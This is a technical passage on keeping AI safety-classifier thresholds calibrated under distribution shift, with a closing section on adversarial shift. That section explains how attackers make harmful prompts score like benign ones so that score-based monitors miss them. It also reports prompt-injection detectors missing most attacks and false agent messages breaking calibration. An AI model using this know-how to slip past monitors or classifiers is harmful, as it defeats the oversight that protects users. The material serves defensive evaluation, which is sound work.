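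Late labels do more damage when the delay depends on the outcome. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that a related monitoring guarantee still holds when labels are late, if the delays are independent of the errors. Chatbot moderation breaks this condition, because users who are wrongly blocked may appeal within minutes, while a missed harmful prompt may be discovered months later or never. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) relaxes the condition by letting labels for errors arrive sooner than labels for correct decisions. It requires that any label that arrives does so within a fixed number of rounds, and that the chance of a label arriving at all meets the paper's conditions. Chatbot moderation doesn't meet these requirements either, since most unflagged prompts never get a label.

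Missing labels affect false positives and false negatives very differently. For false positives, reviewing every flagged prompt is nearly enough, because almost all unflagged prompts are benign.

Labels from flagged prompts alone are worse than no labels for controlling the miss rate. Every harmful prompt that reviewers see is one the classifier caught, so err_t is always 0. With a 10% miss budget and a step size of 0.005, each catch raises α_t by 0.05 percentage points. After 1,800 catches, α_t reaches 100% and the classifier stops flagging harmful prompts, even though the reviewed data show no misses.

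Some methods work with partial feedback. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, handle the case where the true label is visible only if the prediction set contains it, as when a user looks for a document among search results. Their method assumes that the distribution doesn't change, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that assumption. A user who can't find the document in the search results can tell that the set failed, but there is no such sign when a classifier misses a harmful prompt.

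*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) assumes no feedback on the classifier's decisions, and gives the safety monitoring of language models as an example. For each input, the system randomly chooses whether to make a prediction or request the true label. Each random label counts for all the inputs that could have been drawn instead, as in an audit sample. Over *T* inputs, the system requests labels for a share *T*^(−1/3), and its expected coverage falls short of the target by at most an amount proportional to that share. For a million inputs, the share is 1%, or 10,000 labels.

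Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing the queries more cleverly can't improve the guarantee when an adversary chooses the stream in advance. However, the guarantee is for coverage over all traffic. If 1% of a million prompts are harmful, the shortfall could be as large as the whole harmful class, and the 10,000 labels would include only about 100 harmful prompts. To control misses, an operator would have to apply the method to harmful prompts alone, which requires knowing which prompts are harmful.

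### A bound for any shift

An operator who can't identify the shift can still limit the damage if it is small. The total variation distance *d* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. "The classifier flags this prompt" is an event, so for any fixed threshold

new false-positive rate ≤ old false-positive rate + *d*

where *d* is the distance between old and new benign prompts. Split conformal prediction keeps the average of the old rate at or below α, so the new rate averages at most α + *d*. For misses, the same bound holds with the distance between old and new harmful prompts.

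Suppose 5% of benign traffic comes from a new source and the rest is unchanged. Then *d* is at most 0.05, and a false-positive rate budgeted at 1% can rise to at most 6%. A classifier that flagged every prompt from the new source would nearly reach that bound, at 5.95%. If a new jailbreak accounts for 30% of harmful prompts, a 10% miss rate could rise to almost 40%.

An operator who expects *d* to be at most 0.005 can allow for it by setting the threshold for a 0.5% budget, but *d* is hard to measure. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap between the old and new benign scores can replace it, because the only events that matter have the form "the score is above this threshold". This gap is never larger than *d*, but measuring it to within a fraction of a percentage point takes tens of thousands of scores. Measuring the corresponding gap for misses would take tens of thousands of harmful prompts, which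 no operator has.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) refines the bound by letting the operator fix a weight for each calibration item in advance, such as higher weights for recent items. The loss of coverage is then at most a weighted average of distances, one for each item, so old and dissimilar items do less harm. Unlike weighted conformal prediction, this method needs no estimate of the density ratio and works for any kind of shift, but it does not guarantee full coverage. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) combines this weighting with conformal risk control.

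### Weighted thresholds on safety classifiers

Leong tested weighted conformal prediction on the four classifiers from the shift-detection benchmark. After an alarm, the system reweighted 300 calibration prompts and built prediction sets targeting 90% coverage. It abstained whenever a set contained both labels or neither. The weights came from a domain classifier, a logistic regression on the embeddings, and Leong clipped them to between 0.1 and 10.

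The table shows how many percentage points of coverage the unweighted sets lost on 200 prompts after each shift, and how many weighting restored.

| Classifier | Jailbreaks: lost | Regained | Paraphrases: lost | Regained | Suffixes: lost | Regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 8.5 | 16.0 | 51.5 | 39.0 | 32.5 | 2.0 |
| Text-Moderation | 9.0 | 2.0 | 51.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 35.0 | 2.0 | 71.5 | 1.5 | 26.0 | 10.0 |
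| ShieldGemma | 22.5 | 7.5 | 72.5 | 0.5 | 44.5 | 6.0 |

For every classifier except DeBERTa, the weights had almost no effect. The embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, so with only a few hundred prompts the logistic regression separated old from new perfectly. It gave every old prompt almost no chance of being new, so every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1, and equal weights have the same effect as no weights. The effective sample size was about 300 out of 300, which normally indicates a healthy sample, so an operator who checked only that number would have missed the problem.

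Some of the small gains in these rows come from the formula. Leong fixed the new prompt's weight at 1, ten times the weight of each calibration prompt. This raised the threshold from the 90.3rd to the 93rd percentile regardless of the data.

Leong then compressed the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. On the public jailbreaks, this raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The effective sample sizes fell to about 20 and 85, a sign that the weights were now having an effect. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both models' weights did with 128. Leong did not measure coverage with compressed embeddings on the other two shifts.

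A control without any shift suggests that memorisation is part of the problem. Leong split Text-Moderation's embeddings of ordinary prompts at random into "old" and "new". The logistic regression classified 94% of its training examples correctly but did no better than chance on other examples, and 30% of the weights still fell to the minimum. DeBERTa's weights passed the same control. Leong did not run it on the two guard models.

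The coverage figures are harder to interpret than the collapse because all the calibration prompts were benign and all the prompts after the shift were harmful. The classes changed along with the inputs, so this was not covariate shift, and reweighting benign prompts can't show how harmful ones score. The unweighted sets lost coverage at least partly because Leong had calibrated them on the wrong class.

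Leong also didn't measure how often the system abstained, and frequent abstention could explain much of the recovery. A set includes a label if one minus that label's probability is at most some cut-off *q*, so a harmful prompt is covered if its score is at least 1 − *q*. Raising *q* covers more harmful prompts, but once *q* is above 0.5, every score between 1 − *q* and *q* gets both labels, which counts as an abstention. A system that abstained on everything would have 100% coverage. The experiment is good evidence that density-ratio weights can fail silently on safety classifiers, but not that compressing the embeddings makes the classifiers useful again.

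### Changes in how the model runs

A conformal guarantee can also fail when the traffic, the labels and the trained model all stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the model's quantisation, which stores its parameters with fewer bits to save memory, and the temperature applied to its logits. They tested eight small language models on four multiple-choice and classification benchmarks, with three levels of quantisation and four temperatures.

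The table shows average coverage over the eight models, with a target of 90%. The deployed models used 4-bit quantisation and a temperature of 0.5.

| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | With other settings, average | With the worst settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The size of the effect varied so much between models and benchmarks that Doula and Mühlhäuser could not rank the settings from safe to risky. They conclude that either setting alone can cause the failure, although their averages include calibration runs in which both settings differed.

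Temperature and quantisation also affect a guard model's scores. As with temperature scaling, changing the temperature can move scores across any fixed threshold other than 0.5. Quantisation is less predictable because it can change each prompt's logits by a different amount, which can change how the prompts rank.

When the settings vary and the operator can't tell which ones apply, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under each configuration and using the most cautious threshold. This restored coverage in nearly all their tests but made the prediction sets larger. For a false-positive budget, the most cautious threshold is the highest one, which lowers detection under every other configuration. An operator who controls the settings can do better by rescoring the calibration prompts and recomputing the threshold after every change, without any new labels.

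## Redefining and relabelling harm in a specialised domain

Reweighting, harm-rate corrections and conformal thresholds reuse old labels. When a harm classifier moves into medicine, law, finance or biology, some of those labels may be wrong, because the same sentence can pose a different risk in the new setting. The operator then has to decide again what counts as harmful, and people who know the field have to label new examples.

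### Why the old labels stop applying

The risk of answering a question depends partly on things its wording doesn't show, such as who is asking and why. A toxicologist and a poisoner may both need to know which sedatives are hard to detect in a blood test. The risk also depends on what the model can do. A weak model's advice on designing a protein is harmless if it adds nothing to what a textbook already says, but answering the same question is riskier when the model can outperform experts.

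Weighting the calibration data can't correct for a change in what counts as harmful. Suppose reviewers marked all 100 virology prompts in the data benign because the old model couldn't give dangerous help. Under a policy written for a stronger model, 30 of them would count as harmful. Any weighted average of the original labels would still give a harm rate of zero.

Technical vocabulary causes a separate problem. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EXPGUARD*, give the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding one can mislead investors. That request was always harmful, and a classifier that misses it lacks knowledge of finance, which new training examples can supply. Concept shift instead requires new labels for old examples. A move into a specialised domain usually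 requires both new examples and new labels.

### General guards on technical text

Choi and colleagues built a training set and a test set for finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had a language model write harmful prompts around them, along with benign prompts based on Wikipedia articles. Three other models then labelled every item. The training set has 56,653 items, about a third of them from the three domains, and the test set has 2,275. The table shows F1 scores on the test set for five existing classifiers and ExpGuard, the one they trained.

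| Classifier | Finance prompts | Medical prompts | Legal prompts | All prompts | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 94.1% | 91.2% | 94.6% | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| WildGuard | 84.8% | 81.0% | 88.0% | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 84.8% | 77.7% | 85.7% | 82.9% | 87.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 2.4% | 38.5% | 11.8% | 17.3% | 9.3% |
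| OpenAI moderation | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The near-zero scores reflect policy more than vocabulary. OpenAI's service has no category for misinformation or unqualified professional advice, two of the thirteen harms in the test. Perspective API also scored below 1%, as expected, because it measures toxicity and requests to commit fraud can be politely worded.

Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard without the domain data. F1 on prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, about the same as WildGuard's, but F1 on responses fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%. The domain data therefore accounts for most of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard on prompts, but almost none of its 15-point lead on responses. Including the data also slightly raised F1 for prompts on public benchmarks.

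The eight-point gain may be larger than an operator would see on live traffic, because the same procedure produced the training and test prompts. Experts checked only the finance labels. Several of the paper's authors who have worked in banking did this by correcting the models' labels instead of labelling from scratch. The procedure also discarded the 4.8% of domain items on which no two models chose the same category, although ambiguous items are the ones an operator most needs to settle. Some of the remaining labels are debatable. One legal prompt labelled harmful asks how to question potential jurors to exclude those with diverse viewpoints, and lawyers might disagree about where that differs from ordinary jury selection.

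In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents in eight domains. These include finance, law, education and cybersecurity, but not medicine or biology. They used language models to write examples that broke each rule, then to rewrite those as safe examples on the same topic. They tested 19 guards on the resulting benchmark, which has more than 100,000 items.

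They report F1 and detection rates, from which one can work out precision:

precision = F1 × detection rate / (2 × detection rate − F1)

| Guard | Finance: detection | Finance: precision | Law: detection | Law: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 86.0% | 95% | 74.3% | 87% |
| WildGuard | 77.1% | 99% | 63.8% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 82.8% | 53% | 86.6% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6% | 57% | 65.8% | 50% |

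About half of the benchmark's items are unsafe, so flagging at random would give a precision of about 50%. Llama Guard 2 had the highest detection rate of all 19 guards on law, but it was no better than chance at telling a harmful legal request from a harmless one on the same topic. In finance, it flagged nearly three quarters of the safe examples. An operator who tested it only on harmful prompts would have seen its high detection rate but not these false positives.

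The guards' performance also varied widely between domains. Several had F1 scores above 85% on cybersecurity, but none detected more than 56.1% of the violations on code generation, where the harms include insecure programming patterns. All these examples come from language models, so they are better for comparing guards than for predicting error rates in a hospital or a bank.

### Claude Fable 5's biology classifier

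In June 2026 Anthropic released one language model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra classifiers for several topics, including biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted and was available only to vetted partners. Anthropic added the new classifiers because the model had become more capable, and it kept its existing ones for chemical and biological weapons.

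Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an exercise that contributed to this decision. Six PhD-level biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outperformed all three teams with a specialist. Graders estimated that such plans would otherwise have taken an average of 72.5 working days. The result suggested the model could substitute for some specialist knowledge, although six teams is a small sample. Anthropic judged that the model was still below the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, though much less clearly than earlier models had been.

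Fable 5 therefore launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In Anthropic's apps, blocked requests fell back to the latest Claude Opus model, which was less capable in biology. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had arranged for a fallback. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they would sometimes catch benign requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that users complained of harmless requests triggering the classifiers and of sessions stopping mid-task.

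Anthropic released Fable 5 with a wide safety margin, a band of content that its biology classifier blocks even though it is very likely benign. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for which content is allowed or blocked. The company described benign uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for feedback. It then generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and tested it. In testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products. Users could now get answers about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical tasks.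 Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

The August post gives no miss rate for either version of the classifier. Anthropic says only that it verified the new one would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use means useful for both good and harm). The drop in fallbacks is almost no help in estimating misses. Suppose the launch classifier caused 10,000 fallbacks, 100 of them on harmful requests, and the new one causes 1,500 and still catches all 100. If the new one caught only 70 and treated benign requests the same way, it would cause 1,470 fallbacks. The reduction would be 85.3% instead of 85%, a difference too small to reveal the 30 extra misses.

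It is also unclear which fallbacks fell by 85%. In August, Anthropic gave that figure for all biology-related fallbacks, but in September its *Made with Fable 5.1* gave it for fallbacks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If such requests caused 80% of biology-related fallbacks and nothing else changed, cutting their fallbacks by 85% would reduce the total by only 68%.

Part of the improvement may come from a narrower definition of what to block and part from a more accurate classifier, and counting fallbacks doesn't show how much each contributed. The same problem arises in cybersecurity, where Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool with Fable 5.1. It attributed this partly to a decision to let the model search for software vulnerabilities, which is a change of policy. An operator can separate the two effects by running the old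 and new classifiers on the same prompts and labelling those prompts under both the old and new policies.

### Writing the rules and labelling the boundary

An operator moving into a new domain can follow a similar order, starting with the rules. A useful rule specifies the task, the level of detail and, where it matters, the kind of user. For example, a reviewer can judge most prompts using "explain how a vaccine works, but do not troubleshoot the growth of a listed pathogen", but would have to guess using "no dangerous biology". The operator also has to specify which model the rules apply to, because an answer that is safe to allow from one model may be dangerous from a stronger one.

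Experts then label prompts that fall close to the line. Pairs that differ in one detail, like the ones Kang and colleagues generated, are especially useful because they show which detail changes the verdict. At least two experts should label each prompt without seeing a model's label or each other's. They should work mostly from real prompts, since invented ones may miss what practitioners ask.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two experts agree beyond what chance would produce:

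κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raw agreement between two experts can look high just because harm is rare, and kappa corrects for this by accounting for chance agreement. If two virologists agree on 160 of 200 prompts and each marks half of them harmful, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If they agree on 95% of prompts but each marks only 5% harmful, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is 0.47. Choi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for finance prompts, but it measures agreement between the experts' final labels and the models' labels, so it doesn't show how often two bankers would disagree.

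The operator should read the experts' disagreements before averaging their labels. If two experts interpret a rule differently, rewriting the rule and relabelling the affected prompts may settle it. If they disagree about how much an answer would help an attacker, the disagreement reflects real uncertainty, and the labels should preserve it. For example, a prompt that three of five experts consider harmful can have a label of 0.6. Rounding it up to 1 would train the classifier to be more confident than the experts.

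### A calibration map for each domain

The same raw score can correspond to different probabilities of harm in different domains. Kang and colleagues did not use guards' token probabilities to measure risk because they saw no clear evidence that the probabilities were calibrated. An operator can calibrate raw scores by using each domain's labels to fit a calibration map, a function that turns a raw score into a probability of harm.

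Platt scaling, the simplest such map, has two parameters:

log-odds of harm = *a* × log-odds of the score + *b*

A few hundred labelled prompts can be enough if enough of them are harmful. With 50 harmful and 500 benign prompts, the 95% interval for *b* alone is at least ±0.29, so a prompt with a fitted probability of 10% could have a true probability from about 8% to 13%. If the domain has fewer labelled harmful prompts, the operator can take *a* from a larger domain and fit only *b*. That multiplies the odds for every prompt by the same factor, as the harm-rate correction does.

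Isotonic regression assumes nothing about the shape of the curve except that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the items by score and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring group has the lower harm rate. If four equally large groups, in order of score, have harm rates of 2%, 6%, 4% and 30%, the middle two merge and the calibrated probabilities are 2%, 5%, 5% and 30%.

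This flexibility requires more labels, and a common rule of thumb is to use isotonic regression only with 1,000 or more. Each step of the curve depends mainly on the labels in its own score range. Measuring a step with a 10% harm rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 380 labels in that range, so a curve with several well-measured steps can need a few thousand. Isotonic regression can also assign a probability of exactly zero to low scores if none of the labelled prompts there were harmful, and no threshold above zero would then flag any prompt with those scores.

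Harmful prompts are rare, so the operator will usually have to fit either map on a stratified, weighted sample like the audit sample. Neither kind of map can improve a classifier's poor ranking of prompts. ShieldGemma 9B detected 1.0% of the finance violations in Kang and colleagues' benchmark. If a classifier gives harmful and benign prompts the same scores, the operator has to retrain or replace it.

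### Setting the threshold by cost

Once scores are calibrated within a domain, the operator can choose the threshold by comparing the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a prompt is harmful, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Then

expected cost of allowing the prompt = *p* × *M*

expected cost of flagging it = (1 − *p*) × *F*

Flagging is cheaper when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

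*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A threshold of 50% treats the two mistakes as equally bad. The harm rate doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated *p* already accounts for it. If human review of each flag costs *R*, the threshold rises to (*F* + *R*) / (*F* + *M*).

The operator can also compare two thresholds directly. In the running example, one threshold produces 990 false alarms and 200 misses per 100,000 prompts, and a lower one produces 3,960 false alarms and 100 misses. The lower threshold avoids 100 misses but adds 2,970 false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than 29.7 times as bad as a false alarm. This comparison needs only error counts from a properly weighted sample, so it works even when the scores are uncalibrated.

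A fallback model reduces both *F* and *M*. *F* falls because a user who gets an answer from Opus 5 loses less than one who gets a refusal. *M* falls because blocking prevents only the harm that Fable 5's answer would do beyond Opus 5's. If Opus 5 is nearly harmless and nearly as helpful as Fable 5 for ordinary questions, the threshold can be very low.

For the worst harms, *M* is so large and uncertain that the formula is little practical help. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.01%. By the rule of three, an operator would need to label about 30,000 prompts of one kind, and find none harmful, to show that less than 0.01% of that kind are harmful. Few operators could do this for even one narrow topic. Anthropic blocked the whole topic first and allowed parts of it as evidence accumulated, which is reasonable, although it burdens legitimate biologists.

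### Separate thresholds through verified access

Verified access reduces that problem by checking who is asking. Under Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, vetted professionals can use Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development, while all other safeguards remain in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a similar program for security professionals, with three tiers of access and reduced blocking classifiers. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI grants access to selected institutions after considering their biosafety and security controls.

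Splitting the users gives each group its own harm rate. Suppose a service receives 1,000 virology prompts that look alike to the classifier, and 10 are harmful. Professionals send 950 of them, of which one is harmful, and other users send the remaining 50, of which nine are harmful.

| Group | Prompts | Harmful | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Verified professionals | 950 | 1 | 0.1% |
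| Other users | 50 | 9 | 18% |

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%. Without verification, the classifier allows all 1,000 prompts, including the 10 harmful ones. With verification, it flags the 50 prompts from other users, nine of which are harmful, and allows all the professionals' prompts. Verification also makes the user's group part of the input, so a score keeps its meaning when the proportion of professionals changes.

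Each group still needs its own labels and calibration map. Correcting one map for the new harm rate isn't enough, because a detailed laboratory question is strong evidence of something unusual when it comes from the general public but is ordinary among virologists. The verified group's miss rate will be especially hard to measure because the group will have few harmful prompts.

Credentials do not guarantee good intentions. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. A trained scientist may also do more damage with an answer, which raises *M*. In the example, flagging professionals' prompts becomes worthwhile once a miss is more than 949 times as bad as a false alarm, and for biological weapons it plausibly is. Verified access therefore makes most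 sense when vetting also lets the operator monitor accounts and hold institutions responsible.

If the operator tightens the public threshold, legitimate researchers outside the program are worse off than before. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, but Anthropic was working with the government to expand access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms that the public model still sends many flagged biology queries to less capable models.

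### Checking misses after a change

Narrower rules or a higher threshold will let more prompts through, so experts should first label a sample of the prompts that only the old classifier flagged, as in the shadow-deployment comparison. In the Fable-like example above, there would be about 8,500 of these. If experts labelled 300 and found none harmful, up to about 1% of the group, or 85 prompts, could still be harmful. The launch classifier caught only 100 harmful requests, so the new one could still miss most of them. To rule out 10 or more harmful prompts with 95% confidence, experts would have to label about 2,200 and find none harmful.

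A fixed set of harmful prompts written by experts is a cheaper supplement. It should cover every rule, so that a loss on one harm is visible even when detection of another improves, and the operator should not train on it. A fall in the detection rate on this set between versions is a clear warning. Experts also need to review the labels near the boundary whenever the underlying model becomes more capable, even if the classifier and traffic stay the same.

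### Guards that read the policy at run time

Retraining took Anthropic several weeks. A guard that takes the written policy as input could in principle apply a new rule at once, and an operator could give it different rules for doctors and for the public. This would be very useful when policies change often, but only if the guard follows the policy it is given instead of the one it learned in training.

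Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this for images in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. They edited harmful images to remove only the harmful part, then had people label 62 pairs under five policies. The share of images labelled unsafe ranged from zero under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. Existing guards did well under the policy used in their training but much worse under unfamiliar ones, and some lost the ability to follow basic instructions.

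Piao and colleagues then trained a guard in two stages, first to describe harmful content without judging it, and then to give verdicts under a stated policy, with a reward for correct ones. On a separate benchmark of nine kinds of harm, it scored 72.2 overall, against 43.6 for QwenGuard-7B, an existing guard. That benchmark has a single set of labels, so the result is better evidence that the guard can recognise harm in general than that it can switch policies.

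Text guards may perform better than image guards, since the policy and the prompt are both text. However, some of the test policies were deliberately counterintuitive, and specialised rules are often counterintuitive too. A rule that allows a toxicologist's question about lethal doses contradicts most of what a general guard has learned.

An operator can test this before relying on such a guard by changing one rule and rescoring the experts' boundary prompts under the old and new text. The verdicts should change for the prompts the rule covers and stay the same for the rest. If a new exception for clinicians changes 18 of the 20 verdicts it should, but also 30 of 200 unrelated ones, the guard is reacting to the wording in unintended ways. Even a guard that passes needs a new calibration map for each policy, because a score of 0.8 may correspond to an 80% chance of a violation under one policy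 but not under another.

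## When an attacker makes the shift

When a biology department joins a service, the traffic changes for reasons unrelated to the classifier. But attackers look for harmful prompts that the classifier scores low, and look again after every update, so the shift they cause depends on the classifier. Most of the methods described so far fail under this kind of shift, and some make the situation look better than it did before the attack.

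### Why harm appears to fall

Attackers who learn to evade the classifier break the label-shift assumption, because harmful prompts no longer look as they did. Suppose the harm rate in the running example doubles to 2% while evasion cuts the detection rate from 80% to 20%. The flagged share is then

0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 1.38%

which is lower than the original 1.79%. An operator who still assumes 80% detection would estimate

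harm rate = (0.0138 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.48%

The estimated harm rate has halved even though the actual rate has doubled. Per 100,000 prompts, the classifier now misses 1,600 harmful ones instead of 200. If the operator corrects the scores using this estimate, the correction cuts every prompt's estimated odds of harm roughly in half. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.32, so a fixed threshold misses even more harmful prompts.

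Labelling unflagged prompts would reveal the mistake, because about one in 62 is now harmful, compared with one in 490 before. Labelling flagged prompts would not. Of the 1,380 flagged prompts, 400 (29%) are harmful, and reviewers would find about 28% if the harm rate had really fallen to 0.48% with detection unchanged. Expectation-maximisation also fails, because evading prompts score like benign ones and the method counts them as mostly benign.

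Monitors that track a classifier's own scores have the same weakness. Leong took 22 attacks that had changed DeBERTa's verdict from harmful to safe and fed them to monitors on all four classifiers in the benchmark. DeBERTa's monitor missed the attacks in 38 of 40 runs, because DeBERTa scored most of them at about 0.01, close to its scores for harmless prompts. Llama Guard, which the attacks did not target, gave the same inputs an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for ordinary prompts, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

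These counts are not detection rates, because every run reused the same 22 inputs and Leong's software cut off the end of four of them. But the explanation applies beyond these runs. An attack succeeds by making a harmful prompt score like a benign one, and that also keeps the monitor from raising an alert.

### Reweighting and conformal thresholds

Importance weighting needs old prompts that resemble the new ones, but attackers do best where the calibration data contain no such prompts. When Leong estimated weights for attacks optimised against DeBERTa, 92.7% of the weights fell to the minimum of 0.1 and the largest was 0.82. The average weight was therefore at most about 0.15, whereas correct weights average 1. The attacks probably did not resemble the calibration prompts. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because DeBERTa's weights were normal in the control without a shift.

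Even accurate weights soon go out of date. They describe last week's attacks, and once the operator uses them to move the threshold, attackers drop the prompts that no longer work and try others.

Conformal limits on the miss rate fail for a related reason. For any shift, the limit grows by the total variation distance between the old and new harmful prompts. In the running example, the share of harmful prompts below the threshold rises from 20% to 80%, so the distance is at least 0.6. If attackers replace all the familiar harmful prompts with unfamiliar ones, the distance approaches 1, and the only guarantee left is that the miss rate is at most 100%. The adaptive update can't restore a useful limit, because it requires feedback on each miss.

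A 1% limit on false positives can still hold under the same attack, because it depends only on benign prompts. Ordinary users write those prompts, and an attacker doesn't change what novelists or biologists ask, so the distance between old and new benign prompts stays near zero. The limit protects ordinary users but provides no security. In the example, the classifier meets the 1% limit exactly while missing 80% of harmful prompts.

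Some attackers might want false alarms, for instance to exhaust the reviewers or push the operator into raising the threshold. If harmless prompts written for this purpose made up 2% of benign traffic, the false-positive rate could rise to about 3%. The operator can also exceed the false-positive budget by lowering the threshold to catch the attack.

### Detectors on unfamiliar attacks

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured how well the thresholds of three publicly released prompt-injection detectors carry over to new attacks. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Biswas set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 benign prompts and kept it fixed. The table shows miss rates for four families of attack and, in the last row, false positives on ordinary documents.

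| | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, missed | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Jailbreak prompts, missed | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmful content inserted in documents, missed | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Instructions in documents that change the task, missed | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Benign documents, wrongly flagged | 40% | 15% | 3% |

The detectors missed more than half of the direct injections, even though these came from the same dataset as the benign prompts and so involved no shift. They exceeded the 1% false-positive budget on the documents in the last row because Biswas had set the thresholds on standalone prompts.

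Biswas also measured severity, the average of one minus the score over the missed attacks. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and family with at least ten misses, and Biswas concludes that the detectors miss with near-certainty. These values follow largely from the low thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack has to score below the threshold, so severity could not have been lower than 0.972. Even so, an operator who sends only mid-range scores to human reviewers would never find these attacks.

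The ECE would not reveal them either. Biswas proves that *m* confidently missed attacks among *N* items can add at most *m*/*N* to it, so all 1,600 misses in the running example add at most 1.6 percentage points. On harmful content in documents, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an ECE of 0.062 over all items but 0.907 over the attacks alone.

The ECE of 0.062 was never a sign of good calibration, because only 60 of the 838 items were attacks and a detector that scored every item zero would have had an ECE of 0.072. The attack-only figure is useful because it shows how low the attacks score, but it doesn't measure calibration. A detector that scored every item 0.072 would have been perfectly calibrated, yet its error on the attacks alone would have been 0.928.

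Against two small language models with no other defence, 41% and 43% of the injections in documents succeeded, and the ones a detector missed succeeded about as often as the ones it caught. An automated attacker with no access to the detectors' internals then raised miss rates to close to 100%.

Whether new labels would help depends on how the detector fails. Biswas also tested a general language model as a judge. The judge missed 80.5% of the task-changing instructions at its frozen threshold, but its AUROC on them was 0.91, so moving the threshold would catch many of the ones it missed. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.42 on the same attacks, so it usually scored a benign document higher than an attack, and no threshold can fix that.

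### When only the context changes

An attacker may be able to change an item's score without changing the item itself. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open language models on multiple-choice questions, then showed them the same questions with invented messages from other agents that all asserted the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from the 90% target to 74%.

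Weighted conformal prediction does not help here. If the operator treats only the questions as the input, their distribution has not changed, so every importance weight is 1. If the operator also treats the messages as part of the input, the calibration data contain nothing like them, so the weights are undefined.

A selective attacker can also do more damage than the average shows. Hu and Su simulated an attacker who doesn't know the correct answers and targets only the 10% of questions on which the system is least confident. Coverage fell from 92% to 52% on those questions, but only from 90% to 86% overall. Sending uncertain cases to a person gave partial protection, because the false messages sometimes made the system confident. When pressure changed a correct answer to a wrong one, the four models combined committed to the attacker's answer 12% of the time, compared with 71% for the largest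 single model tested.

These were question-answering systems, not harm classifiers. But a guard model that reads a whole conversation, or the web pages an agent has opened, also takes in text that an attacker may control. An operator who calibrates it on isolated prompts has no guarantee that it will be calibrated on those inputs.

### Planning for the response

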